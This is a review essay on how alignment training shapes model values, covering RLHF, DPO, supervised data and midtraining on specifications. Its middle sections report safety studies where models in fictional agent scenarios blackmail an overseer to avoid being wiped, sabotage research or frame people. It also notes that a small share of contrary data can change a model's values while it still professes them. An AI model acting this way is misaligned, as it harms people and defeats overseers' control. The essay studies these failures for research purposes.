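The second experiment, InstructGPT, covered a much wider range of tasks and became the template for later chatbots. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, screened partly for their ability to spot harmful answers. The contractors wrote demonstrations for the SFT stage, which used about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt in another dataset of about 33,000. The researchers trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175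 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

| Outcome | Result for InstructGPT | Compared with | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers' overall preference | Won 73% of comparisons | The 175-billion-parameter SFT model | Mostly helpfulness |
| Labellers' overall preference | Won 85% of comparisons | GPT-3 | Mostly helpfulness |
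| Truthful and informative answers to trick questions | About twice as many | GPT-3 | Truthfulness |
| Invented facts in tasks based on a given text | 21% of answers, against 41% | GPT-3 | Truthfulness |
| Toxicity when the prompt asks for respect | About 25% fewer toxic answers | GPT-3 | Close to values |
| Toxicity without that request | About the same | GPT-3 | Close to values |
| Toxicity in human ratings | More toxic | The SFT model | Close to values |
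| Bias about gender and other social groups | No improvement | GPT-3 | Close to values |

The 73% is the most informative figure, because the SFT model had learned from demonstrations by the same group of labellers. But InstructGPT had also been through SFT before it was trained on a second, larger dataset, so the figure measures what comparisons add to demonstrations, not how well they would work alone. Most of the results on truthfulness and toxicity use GPT-3 as the baseline, and GPT-3 had been through neither stage, so SFT may account for some of the improvement.

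Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, which suggests that the preferences were not peculiar to the people who supplied them. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%. The training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. However, all the labellers worked on the same project under similar instructions, so this is weak evidence about how people with very different moral views would choose.

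Labellers rated the SFT model's answers the least toxic but also liked them least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that many were very short or degenerate. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful and much more toxic when asked to be toxic, which suggests that it had mainly learned to follow instructions. This fits its training, in which labellers put helpfulness first even when a user asked for something harmful.

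Ouyang and colleagues did try to measure something closer to values. Labellers noted whether each answer expressed an opinion or a moral judgement, but too few answers did so for a statistically significant comparison. Labellers also rated whether answers were potentially harmful at first, but the researchers dropped this rating because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. The researchers state that they aligned the model to the preferences of a particular group of labellers and researchers, not to "human values" in any broader sense.

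One side effect of InstructGPT's training suggests that comparisons can still pass on a standard. The researchers had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, meaning an appropriate admission of uncertainty, and they suspect that this is partly why the model hedged so much. It hedged even where doing so made no sense. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

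### Why a reward model should add nothing

Training through a reward model works well in practice, but it's not obvious why. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) start from the data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory that processing data can lose information but never create it. If a reward model learns from a thousand human verdicts, its score for a new answer is an extrapolation from those verdicts, not a further human judgement. Panchenko makes the same point in *RLHF without RL*, observing that new data enter RLHF only when developers train the reward model. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, in *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, even argue that RLHF implicitly imitates the distribution of the preference data.

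Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO produce the same model if the reward model can represent exactly the same set of rewards that language models imply in DPO, and if training always finds the exact optimum. Under these assumptions, learning the reward first does not improve the result.

They prove a related result for demonstrations. Suppose developers train a model to prefer each demonstration to an answer it has just written. With a simple linear loss, the average update is identical to that of SFT. The model's own answers contribute nothing on average because its probabilities must add up to one, so pushing down every answer in proportion to how often the model gives it has no net effect. The model's answers matter only when something distinguishes the good ones from the bad ones.

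These theorems compare different ways of using the same data. They undermine the idea that a reward model or fresh answers add something by themselves, but they don't affect the claims that people judge better than they write or that rejected answers are informative.

Yet Swamy and colleagues found a clear advantage for online training when they tested this on the Reddit summaries. They trained the same SFT model further in two ways. The offline version used DPO on the stored human comparisons. For the online version, they trained a reward model on those same comparisons, had the language model write 25 summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Both versions used the same settings and number of training steps. With GPT-4o as judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across the amounts of human data they tried.

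They then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that extra samples helped by making optimisation easier. Reward models also kept their advantage when the data was narrow, which counts against the idea that they benefited only from being able to learn from more varied data. Reward models did judge summaries more accurately than the DPO model's implied rewards, but it was still unclear why they learned better from the same comparisons.

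They answer that judging can be simpler to learn than generating. Anyone who knows the rules can check a completed sudoku, but completing one takes much more skill. Similarly, a few simple features may separate good summaries from bad ones, even though writing a good summary is hard. A reward model can learn those features from limited data, and reinforcement learning then only has to look for answers that score well on them. DPO has to learn the harder skill directly from the comparisons, which should be a disadvantage only when data is limited.

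This explanation's predictions held up. A reward model much smaller than the language model picked summaries about as well as one of equal size, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. Swamy and colleagues also created two tasks in which judging should be no easier than writing. In one, the summaries were only two words long, and the online advantage shrank to about one percentage point at most. In the other, they scored summaries with ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words match a human summary in the same order. A judge would need to know the human summary to predict that score, and a model that knew it could copy it. The online version had no advantage on this task. This is good evidence, but it comes from one kind of task and small models, and shortening a summary to two words changes more than the difficulty of writing it.

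### Is judging easier on moral questions?

Researchers do not appear to have run these tests on moral questions, and there is reason to doubt that the result would carry over. Suppose someone asks whether to report a colleague who pads his expenses, and the model may answer only yes or no. A person has to know the right answer to judge the model's, so judging is as hard as answering, much as it is with the two-word summaries.

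Longer answers give a judge more to compare. The judge may notice that one reply leaves out the colleague's side of the story, even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves. But clarity, tone and thoroughness are probably easier to judge than whether the advice is right. If reward models learn simple features first, as Swamy and colleagues suppose, they may learn what good moral advice sounds like before they learn what makes it good. Reinforcement learning would then improve how the advice sounds without changing what it recommends.

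*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the moral reasoning of 13 models on a scale from developmental psychology. Almost all their explanations fell in the highest stages, regardless of model size, and some models gave reasons that did not match the action they chose. The study suggests that alignment training taught the models to talk like mature moral reasoners, though it notes that this is an inference from correlations. A judge who rewards sophisticated moral language would therefore learn little about what a model will choose. AI judges might not do much better, since *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' moral verdicts were unstable and that explicit deliberation made them only slightly more stable.

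A different problem with human judges is that they sometimes disagree with one another. When Stiennon and his co-authors compared summaries themselves, they agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, but about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed. They evidently shared a standard that a reward model could learn. People who disagree about abortion may still disagree after hours of discussion, because they may not share a standard.

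Such disagreement can make it impossible to assign consistent scores. Suppose three annotators compare three answers to the immigration question, where one argues for more immigration, one argues for less, and one presents both sides. The first annotator ranks "more" first, then "both sides", then "less". The second prefers "both sides", then "less", then "more". The third favours less immigration and dislikes answers that don't take a side, so she ranks "less" first, then "more", then "both sides". Two of the three prefer "more" to "both sides", two prefer "both sides" to "less", and two prefer "less" to "more". No set of scores can match all three majority preferences. Swamy and colleagues mention the problem as a limit of current reward models and suggest models that compare two answers without giving each a score.

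Some evidence also supports the advocates. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tests whether models do what they judge to be right. The researchers ask a model what someone should do in a given scenario, then put it in that person's place and record what it does. They note earlier reports of leading models that recognised an ethical violation in their own reasoning and went ahead anyway. If a model judges better than it acts, developers could use its judgements to correct its actions. That would make it more consistent, but its values would be no better than its judgements, and developers would still need a source for those.

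### SFT on the best of several answers

Developers who want a model to learn from human comparisons may not need reinforcement learning. Rejection sampling uses human judgements to pick the best of several answers by the model, then trains the model on that answer with ordinary SFT.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reported good results from an early test. A model revised its summaries in response to just 100 pieces of written human feedback, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best of several revisions. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% after SFT on the model's first drafts and 35% for InstructGPT. The margins of error were about five points, and InstructGPT was a general-purpose model, with summarisation making up only about 4% of the prompts in its comparison data.

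*Why do we need RLHF?* raises a similar doubt about the standard method. In the results for Meta's chatbot Llama 2, a reward model scored the SFT model's answers almost as highly as those of the RLHF models. Much of RLHF's benefit might therefore come from reducing exposure bias, which any method that trains on the model's own answers can do.

Recent experiments suggest that how recently the model wrote the answers it trains on often matters more than the training objective. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it on the correct, reasonably short ones. When they drew new solutions at every step, the model's reasoning became much shorter and stayed accurate. Its reasoning shortened less and its accuracy fell substantially when they drew solutions in large batches and replaced them only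 occasionally.

Fresh answers help DPO too. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) compared five rounds of DPO, each on new summaries, with five passes over the first round's data. The model trained on new summaries improved considerably more, while the other stopped improving early and got worse after the first pass. *CroCo* (2026), a study of training across languages, found that DPO on another model's answers gained at most 1.7 points over the starting model and often nothing. It still beat SFT on the same data, which suggests that the rejected answers were themselves useful.

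*Aletheia* (2026) separates the two effects more directly, in models trained to check computer code. SFT on fresh successful answers beat SFT on stored ones by 13.6 points for the smallest model and 8.6 for the largest. A method that also learned from failures did better still at every size, although its answers were only partly fresh. SFT on the best answers therefore captures much of the benefit of on-policy training but does not teach the model what it could learn from the bad ones. None of these studies was designed to measure values, and in most of them a program or a reward model judged the answers.

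A model's own answers are not always the best ones to learn from. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, used DPO to train several models on either their own answers or stored answers from other models, with the same reward model judging both. They measured how often the trained models beat a reference answer. Llama-3 gained 9.5 points from its own answers and 3.1 from stored ones. Zephyr, which started out much weaker, gained 5.6 from its own and 12.7 from stored ones. But after a round of training on stored answers, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own answers and 3.0 from more stored ones. Phi-2, the smallest of the three, got worse when trained on its own answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples, and benefits from its own answers once these are good enough.

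The same limit would apply to values. If a model gives the even-handed answer on immigration with probability 0.2, a batch of four answers will include it 59% of the time, and a judge can then select it. If the probability is 0.001, even a batch of 64 will include it only about 6% of the time, so in most batches even a perfect judge would have no even-handed answer to choose. A demonstration can supply the missing answer. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes this as one of the main uses of SFT, which can introduce patterns that the model would not reliably produce by itself.

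## The case for carefully chosen supervised data

The SFT models that did worse than RLHF models at summarizing Reddit posts had learned from whatever summaries users had written, and the early moral datasets consisted mostly of short verdicts from crowd workers. Defenders of supervised data think such training falls short because the examples are badly chosen, not because it is supervised. They think a fairly small dataset can shape a model's values if its writers first decide which values they want, write every example to fit them, and explain the reasons.

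### Eighty answers

An early test used only 80 examples. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) first wrote down positions on eight sensitive topics. For example, the model should be nonpartisan on politics unless human rights or the law were at stake, and it should treat beauty as subjective. A professional writer then answered 80 questions in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history and housing policy. The other ten targeted topics on which GPT-3 had done badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?"

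Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Raters scored how well each answer matched the chosen positions, without knowing which model had written it. The fine-tuned models scored significantly higher on every topic, and the gain grew with model size. A classifier also rated their answers less toxic, and the largest model did about as well on most tests of ability as it had before fine-tuning.

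Only six of the 40 test questions resembled a question in the training data, so the models had applied the positions to new cases. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that the examples brought out views already present in GPT-3's pretraining text. They add that the same process could in theory support nearly any position.

To check whether good writing alone would have the same effect, the researchers trained other models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. These models scored between the original GPT-3 and the value-targeted models on toxicity. But the passages were not answers to questions, so some of the value-targeted models' advantage in the ratings may have come from learning to answer questions in a measured tone. Some prejudices also remained after fine-tuning. When the researchers prompted the models to describe Muslims, the most distinctive words from some of the smaller fine-tuned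 models still concerned terrorism.

### Is alignment superficial?

Two years later, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 carefully selected examples and called the result LIMA. According to *OpenScholar* (2024), people judged LIMA's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use when talking to people.

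*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) supports the part about format but calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on growing numbers of worked maths problems. About 100 were enough to teach it the expected layout, but its reasoning kept improving as they added more. They also found that a copy trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples solved 14.7% of the test problems, while one trained on 1,000 maths problems solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time and the more accurate model's 0.24% of the time. LIMA's success against GPT-4 also rested on preference judgements, so style may explain part of it.

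Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose to measure how much information someone must add to a model before it does a task well:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

In this formula, *P* is a program that can use the model's parameters θ, and *C* is the length of the shortest such program that scores at least δ on the task *T*. If the program fine-tunes the model, the training data count towards its length. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or gigabytes, but post-training shortened the necessary program by several orders of magnitude. By this measure,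 post-training makes the abilities a model gained in pretraining far easier to reach.

Style is also hard to separate from ability. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts a step-by-step layout as superficial, but finds that it helped a model reach correct answers more consistently. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a study of a one-billion-parameter model, concludes that a little SFT can teach the form of an answer while reinforcement learning improves the reasoning.

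These studies measured maths, translation and similar skills, not values. A value may be more like a format than like skill at maths, because a pretrained model can already write characters with many different values, and post-training may only have to select one. Picking one character out of a million takes only about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is about a million. If post-training works this way, as Marks and colleagues suggest, 80 good answers could be plenty. But taken together, those answers would have to be ones that only the intended character would give.

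### Good conduct with and without reasons

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has published the most detailed evidence on what the examples need to contain. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies fictional scenarios in which a model works as an autonomous agent and can protect itself or its goals by harming someone. In the best-known one, the model learns from company emails that it is about to be wiped and that the man in charge of the wipe is having an affair, so it can blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's shorter account of the research, also titled *Teaching Claude why*.

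Claude Opus 4 had been trained with RLHF, but nearly all of its alignment data was ordinary chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in unfamiliar situations the Claude 4 models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. In support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

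The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations much like the tests. They had the model respond to thousands of invented scenarios and used an AI judge to select about 10,000 transcripts in which it had resisted the temptation to misbehave. After training on these, the model still chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime at an average rate of 15%, down from 22%. Selecting the transcripts with the reward model from Claude's RLHF worked even less well, probably because its scores were a poor measure of conduct in such situations.

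Next, they changed how the model wrote its responses by instructing it to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, act openly and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted the instruction before training so that the model would learn to respond this way unprompted. This brought the rate down to about 3%.

The model behaves well in both sets of transcripts but explains itself differently. In an example from the first set, it declines to sabotage a rival AI system after discussing at length how the rival threatens its goals. In an example from the second, it lists its ethical obligations, notes that changing performance data would be falsification, and decides to object through proper channels. The researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning, so these explanations were part of the answers it learned to give.

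Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The amount of data does not explain the difference, since they got similar results in a partial repeat with 8,000 transcripts in each set. But the temporary instruction also asked for openness, respect for rules and deference to humans, so the second set may have shown better conduct as well as better reasons. A cleaner test would keep each decision the same and vary only the explanation.

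### Advice on other people's dilemmas

A model trained on situations that resemble a test may learn to pass the test and little else. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which the user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid says that attacks now move faster than staff can approve countermeasures. He asks how much of the network automated defences should be allowed to affect without human approval. The model declines to name a figure, because that decision belongs to people who know the grid. It suggests letting automation handle small, reversible steps, keeping human approval for serious ones, and finding out why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers.

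Just 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like data:

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like situations, filtered for good conduct | About 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like situations, with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
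| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The model trained on the advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included test-like situations, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on test-like situations.

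The quality of the advice depended heavily on how the researchers produced it. They started from *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants Claude to have, and divided it into sections. For each section, they had Claude invent a relevant difficult situation, draft the user's message and improve the draft. Claude then answered the message under a temporary instruction to follow the constitution. Finally, Claude reread the exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section better.

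Leaving out the step that improved the user's message raised the rate of misaligned choices to only 2%, a change within the margin of error. Leaving out the final rewriting raised it to 19%, almost as high as with no extra training. Advice on moral dilemmas therefore did little good unless a model had carefully revised it.

Rewriting could supply answers that rejection sampling, which produced the filtered transcripts, would rarely have found. But rewriting worked only because Claude could recognise a better answer when given the constitution, which determined what counted as better.

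### Documents and stories

Developers can also train a model on ordinary documents that describe good behaviour, instead of conversations that give it answers to copy. The training objective is the same as in SFT. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write imitations of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, some of them critical. They added fictional stories about AIs that behave well, including about 12,000 that showed healthy habits of mind such as setting boundaries and staying calm in difficult conversations.

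They trained a base model on these texts and then on a small set of ordinary chats. With a large collection, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Adding the stories reduced misaligned choices by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. Larger collections worked better, up to the largest they tried, about 350 million tokens.

A model might memorise a constitution without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models whose answers to open-ended questions fit the constitution better also blackmailed less, which suggests that they had learned more than the wording. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap.

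The researchers also tested whether the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning, using four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only ordinary SFT, and the other three had been trained on the constitution documents and then on different chat data. All four then went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. According to Anthropic, the versions that started out better aligned remained so throughout. This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because the reinforcement learning rewarded much the same behaviour as the documents described.

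OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a worse result from a harsher test. Researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well in fictional scenarios, then trained it to reason about maths, coding and related questions, without any safety training. The documents still had some effect on its answers to multiple-choice questions like those scenarios. But in realistic tests of the model as an agent, it did no differently on average from a model that had never seen the documents. In most of the chat tests, documents about misbehaving AIs helped as much as documents about well-behaved ones.

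The two studies used different documents as well as different later training, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the disagreement. OpenAI's documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) and, unlike Anthropic's, did not explain a specification for the model's own character. Tests in that paper suggest that examples of AI behaviour in high-stakes situations work better than general stories about good AIs.

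### The same examples, different values

An example answer, like a moral label, rarely reveals the reason behind it. Suppose the demonstration for the immigration question gives the arguments on both sides. A fair-minded adviser might answer this way, but so might a timid one who avoids taking a position on anything. If someone asked whether vaccines cause autism, the fair-minded adviser would say that the evidence shows they don't, while the timid one would again present two sides.

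Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, demonstrated this problem with an experiment on cheese preferences. They wrote two specifications that recommended the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, for different reasons. One based them on favouring affordable things, and the other on favouring things associated with America. They trained one copy of a small Llama base model on documents about each specification, a stage called midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning. Then they fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

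After training, the first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Since the demonstrations were identical, they alone cannot have determined which value each model learned.

A simple calculation shows why documents and stated reasons might both help. Treat training as a search for the character who would have written the examples, and compare the two advisers:

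$$\frac{P(\text{fair} \mid \text{examples})}{P(\text{timid} \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(\text{fair})}{P(\text{timid})} \times \frac{P(\text{examples} \mid \text{fair})}{P(\text{examples} \mid \text{timid})}$$

If both advisers are equally likely to give every example answer, the last fraction is 1, and no number of examples will change the odds. If the fair-minded adviser is 1.5 times as likely to give each answer, ten independent examples multiply the odds by 58. Stating a reason makes an answer more distinctive, which increases the last fraction. Documents change the starting odds instead. This calculation only loosely resembles real training, but it fits both the cheese experiment and the difference between examples of good conduct with and without reasons.

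Li and colleagues then applied the method to scenarios like Anthropic's blackmail test. They wrote a specification that explains, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement. Training on documents about this specification, followed by SFT on simple conversations, cut the rate of misaligned choices from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Without the documents, SFT on conversations that included the model's reasoning reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. With enough of these conversations, though, the second model did about as well without the documents as with them.

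The researchers also compared three specifications built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third added more detailed rules. Both additions reduced misaligned choices. Explanations were better than detailed rules at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm. In one Qwen model, this happened 20% of the time with only the rules, 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with explanations.

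### How easily contrary examples undo the documents

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment with six models and found weaker results. They tested whether combining the documents with the cheese examples had an effect beyond what each does separately. This extra effect was clear in six of twelve cases and marginal in a seventh.

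They also designed their own test, in which a model assigns crews to trading ships in an invented world. Some models trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter, which gives work to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year. Others trained on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them then trained on 8,192 examples in which both approaches lead to the same choice. When the two approaches later conflicted, the first group followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time.

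The result changed when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that contradicted the documents. Charter-following in the first group fell to 13%, and profit-seeking in the second fell to 46%. The calculation above also predicts a large shift, because the 164 examples were the only ones that distinguished the two motives, and all of them favored the same one. The shift is still a serious problem for developers, because 2% of a large dataset can easily be wrong. The altered model also went on endorsing the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

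Documents about the charter also helped only partly with rules that the examples never demonstrated. In another experiment, the fine-tuning data covered five of the charter's seven rules. One large model followed the other two 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%.

On the blackmail-type scenarios, Baines and colleagues confirmed the main finding of Li and colleagues, with a misalignment rate of 6% for one Qwen model. When they reversed 2% of the example answers so that they broke the specification, the rate rose to 31%. Without the documents it was 65%, so the documents gave partial protection.

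Ordinary training data can weaken the effect of documents too, even when it doesn't contradict them. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to teach a small Llama model compassion for animals, using either about 2,500 documents or a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The documents presented concern for animal welfare as something that competent institutions and well-trained AI systems naturally show, but never told the model to care about animals. On an AI-graded test of 26 questions, the model trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%.

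The comparison was uneven, because the documents contained 5.12 million training tokens and the answers only 0.19 million. The advantage also disappeared with further training. After 2,500 ordinary examples unrelated to animals, the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were 52.2% and 51.7%. Brazilek and Tidmarsh list survival through later fine-tuning among their contributions, but these figures are evidence against this. The documents about animals also made the model more compassionate towards people, whom they had never mentioned, and this effect did last through some ordinary fine-tuning.

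Developers normally use far more than 5,000 ordinary examples, although they can also use far more documents. The scores are also hard to interpret because both rose between the last two measurements, even though the extra examples were not about animals. The test therefore probably measures skill at answering questions as well as compassion.

### Does the training have to be supervised?

Kutasov and colleagues used SFT for most of their experiments because it let them try many datasets quickly, and they do not claim that it works better than reinforcement learning. They mention seeing similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards. Claude's actual training combines documents, SFT and reinforcement learning, and they say that their methods cannot replace good reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers have pursued a similar aim mainly through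 rewards. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report broad improvements from training on realistic scenarios.

Both sides of the argument about supervised data can cite *Teaching Claude Why*. Critics of bare demonstrations can point out that 10,000 examples of good conduct barely helped, even on tests that closely resembled them. Defenders of supervised data can reply that 3 million tokens of better examples nearly eliminated the problem with the same training objective. The content of the examples therefore matters a great deal, but the researchers did not train a model on human comparisons of equal quality, so we can't tell whether comparisons would have done better or worse.

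The evidence also comes mostly from a company studying its own models. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models and have no systematic evidence about larger ones. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but Anthropic changed many parts of its training during that time. Models with a perfect score on one test may also still fail in other ways. Anthropic (2026) has since searched for new failures in simulations with models from six companies, including its own.

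Reinforcement learning can also change what a model does with values it learned from documents. When Baines and colleagues replaced SFT with reinforcement learning in the shipping test, the documents increased charter-following by only 8%, compared with 34% under SFT. The researchers also trained a version that reasoned before answering. It often discussed the charter's rules, and sometimes quoted the documents word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew.

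## The case that both methods freeze a snapshot of values

Advocates of comparisons and defenders of careful demonstrations disagree about which human judgements to collect, but other critics think both sides overlook that these judgements go out of date. A comparison records what one person preferred on one day, so a reward model trained on comparisons becomes outdated just as a set of demonstrations does. On this view, both methods preserve what certain people once thought, and neither gives the model a way to detect that people have changed their minds.

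### Reward models age too

RLHF trains a model on new answers, but the reward model still scores them based on old comparisons. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) points out that the usual process assumes a single pass over a fixed preference dataset, so developers have to repeat the whole process to account for later changes in regulations or cultural norms.

An outdated reward model can leave a chatbot further from current opinion than outdated demonstrations would. Suppose 73% of annotators once preferred the two-sided answer to the immigration question, but only 40% do now. SFT on answers in the old proportions gives the two-sided answer 73% of the time. In the earlier example, RLHF with a small penalty (β = 0.25) raised that answer's share from 20% to 93%, whereas the same training on new comparisons would lower it from 20% to about 5%. Exaggerating the majority's preference makes the error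 larger when the majority changes. A larger penalty would reduce the exaggeration, but *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that it only limits how far the model moves and does not correct an outdated reward.

People's moral judgements can change within two weeks. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as their number of dependent children, how much they used to drink and their time on the waiting list. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and six of these came up twice in every session. The 404 people analysed each completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient.

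The researchers also trained simple models to predict people's choices. The models' error rates were 5 to 16% higher for people whose answers and apparent reasoning were both unstable, and these people's error rates grew over time. Two weeks is too short for a society's norms to change, so this is evidence about individuals. Some participants seemed to consider fewer features as the study went on, while others seemed to vary at random. A reward model trained on the choices of thousands of people would average out much of the random variation, but not a shift that most of them share.

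### Preferences as proxies

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers are wrong to treat preferences as the target of alignment at all. They call the usual approach "preferentist" because it assumes that preferences represent human values adequately and that a system is aligned if it satisfies those preferences. In their view, people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is only a proxy for these.

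Like a moral label, a preference leaves out the reason behind it. Suppose an annotator prefers the two-sided answer on immigration because she thinks a chatbot with millions of users shouldn't try to sway voters. If a student preparing for a debate asked for the best case for one side, the same annotator might approve a one-sided answer. A reward model that had learned only that she likes two-sided answers would get this case wrong. Someone who knew her reason could predict both judgments.

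Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person evaluates the options by each relevant value, weighs those values against one another where possible, and then chooses. A comparison records only the choice. But sometimes the weighing fails, as when someone choosing between staying in a democracy where they risk poverty and moving to a rich country without political freedom finds neither option better, without finding them equally good. A reward model still has to give both options a score.

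People's preferences also change for different reasons, such as learning new facts, reflecting, adapting to what is available, or deliberately taking up a new way of life. If someone has only learned new facts, an AI system can aim at what they would have preferred had they known those facts earlier. But if their values have changed, their new preferences may be no better informed than the old ones, and which of them a model should satisfy cannot be determined from preferences alone. Dated comparisons would show that people's judgments had changed, but not why.

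*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) makes the related complaint that preferences mix values with other signals, so an addict's craving counts as an authentic preference. Economists have proposed correcting preferences for bias or excluding choices made under addiction, but each method needs a standard from outside the preferences to decide what to exclude. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current ways of fine-tuning on preferences treat them as uniform and static, even within frameworks meant to accommodate many values.

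None of this rules out collecting comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that annotators in RLHF usually judge which answer is more helpful or less harmful, often under detailed instructions, rather than saying what they want for themselves. Their judgements are evidence about a standard, which is the real target. For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose the ideal of a good assistant, which everyone affected should help to negotiate. Such an assistant would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, leave hard choices to the user, and allow the user's values to develop without manipulating them. On this account, developers can revise the standard directly when it changes, and old comparisons become evidence of what it used to be.

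Defenders of preferences have a good reply, which Stuart Russell set out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* before Zhi-Xuan and co-authors wrote. Russell, a computer scientist, proposes machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences but which start out uncertain what those preferences are. They keep learning from people's behaviour while they run, so they don't rely on a snapshot. If that works, the problem is collecting preferences only once, rather than aiming at preferences. Uncertainty also gives a machine a reason to defer to people and let them switch it off.

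Russell also makes a moral argument that people, unlike machines, are entitled to pursue their own objectives. Somebody has to write any standard of good assistance that overrides what people want. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to write it, and when an assistant may resist a user's stated wishes for their long-term good. Even a standard that everyone agreed on in 2024 would be a snapshot of the values people held then.

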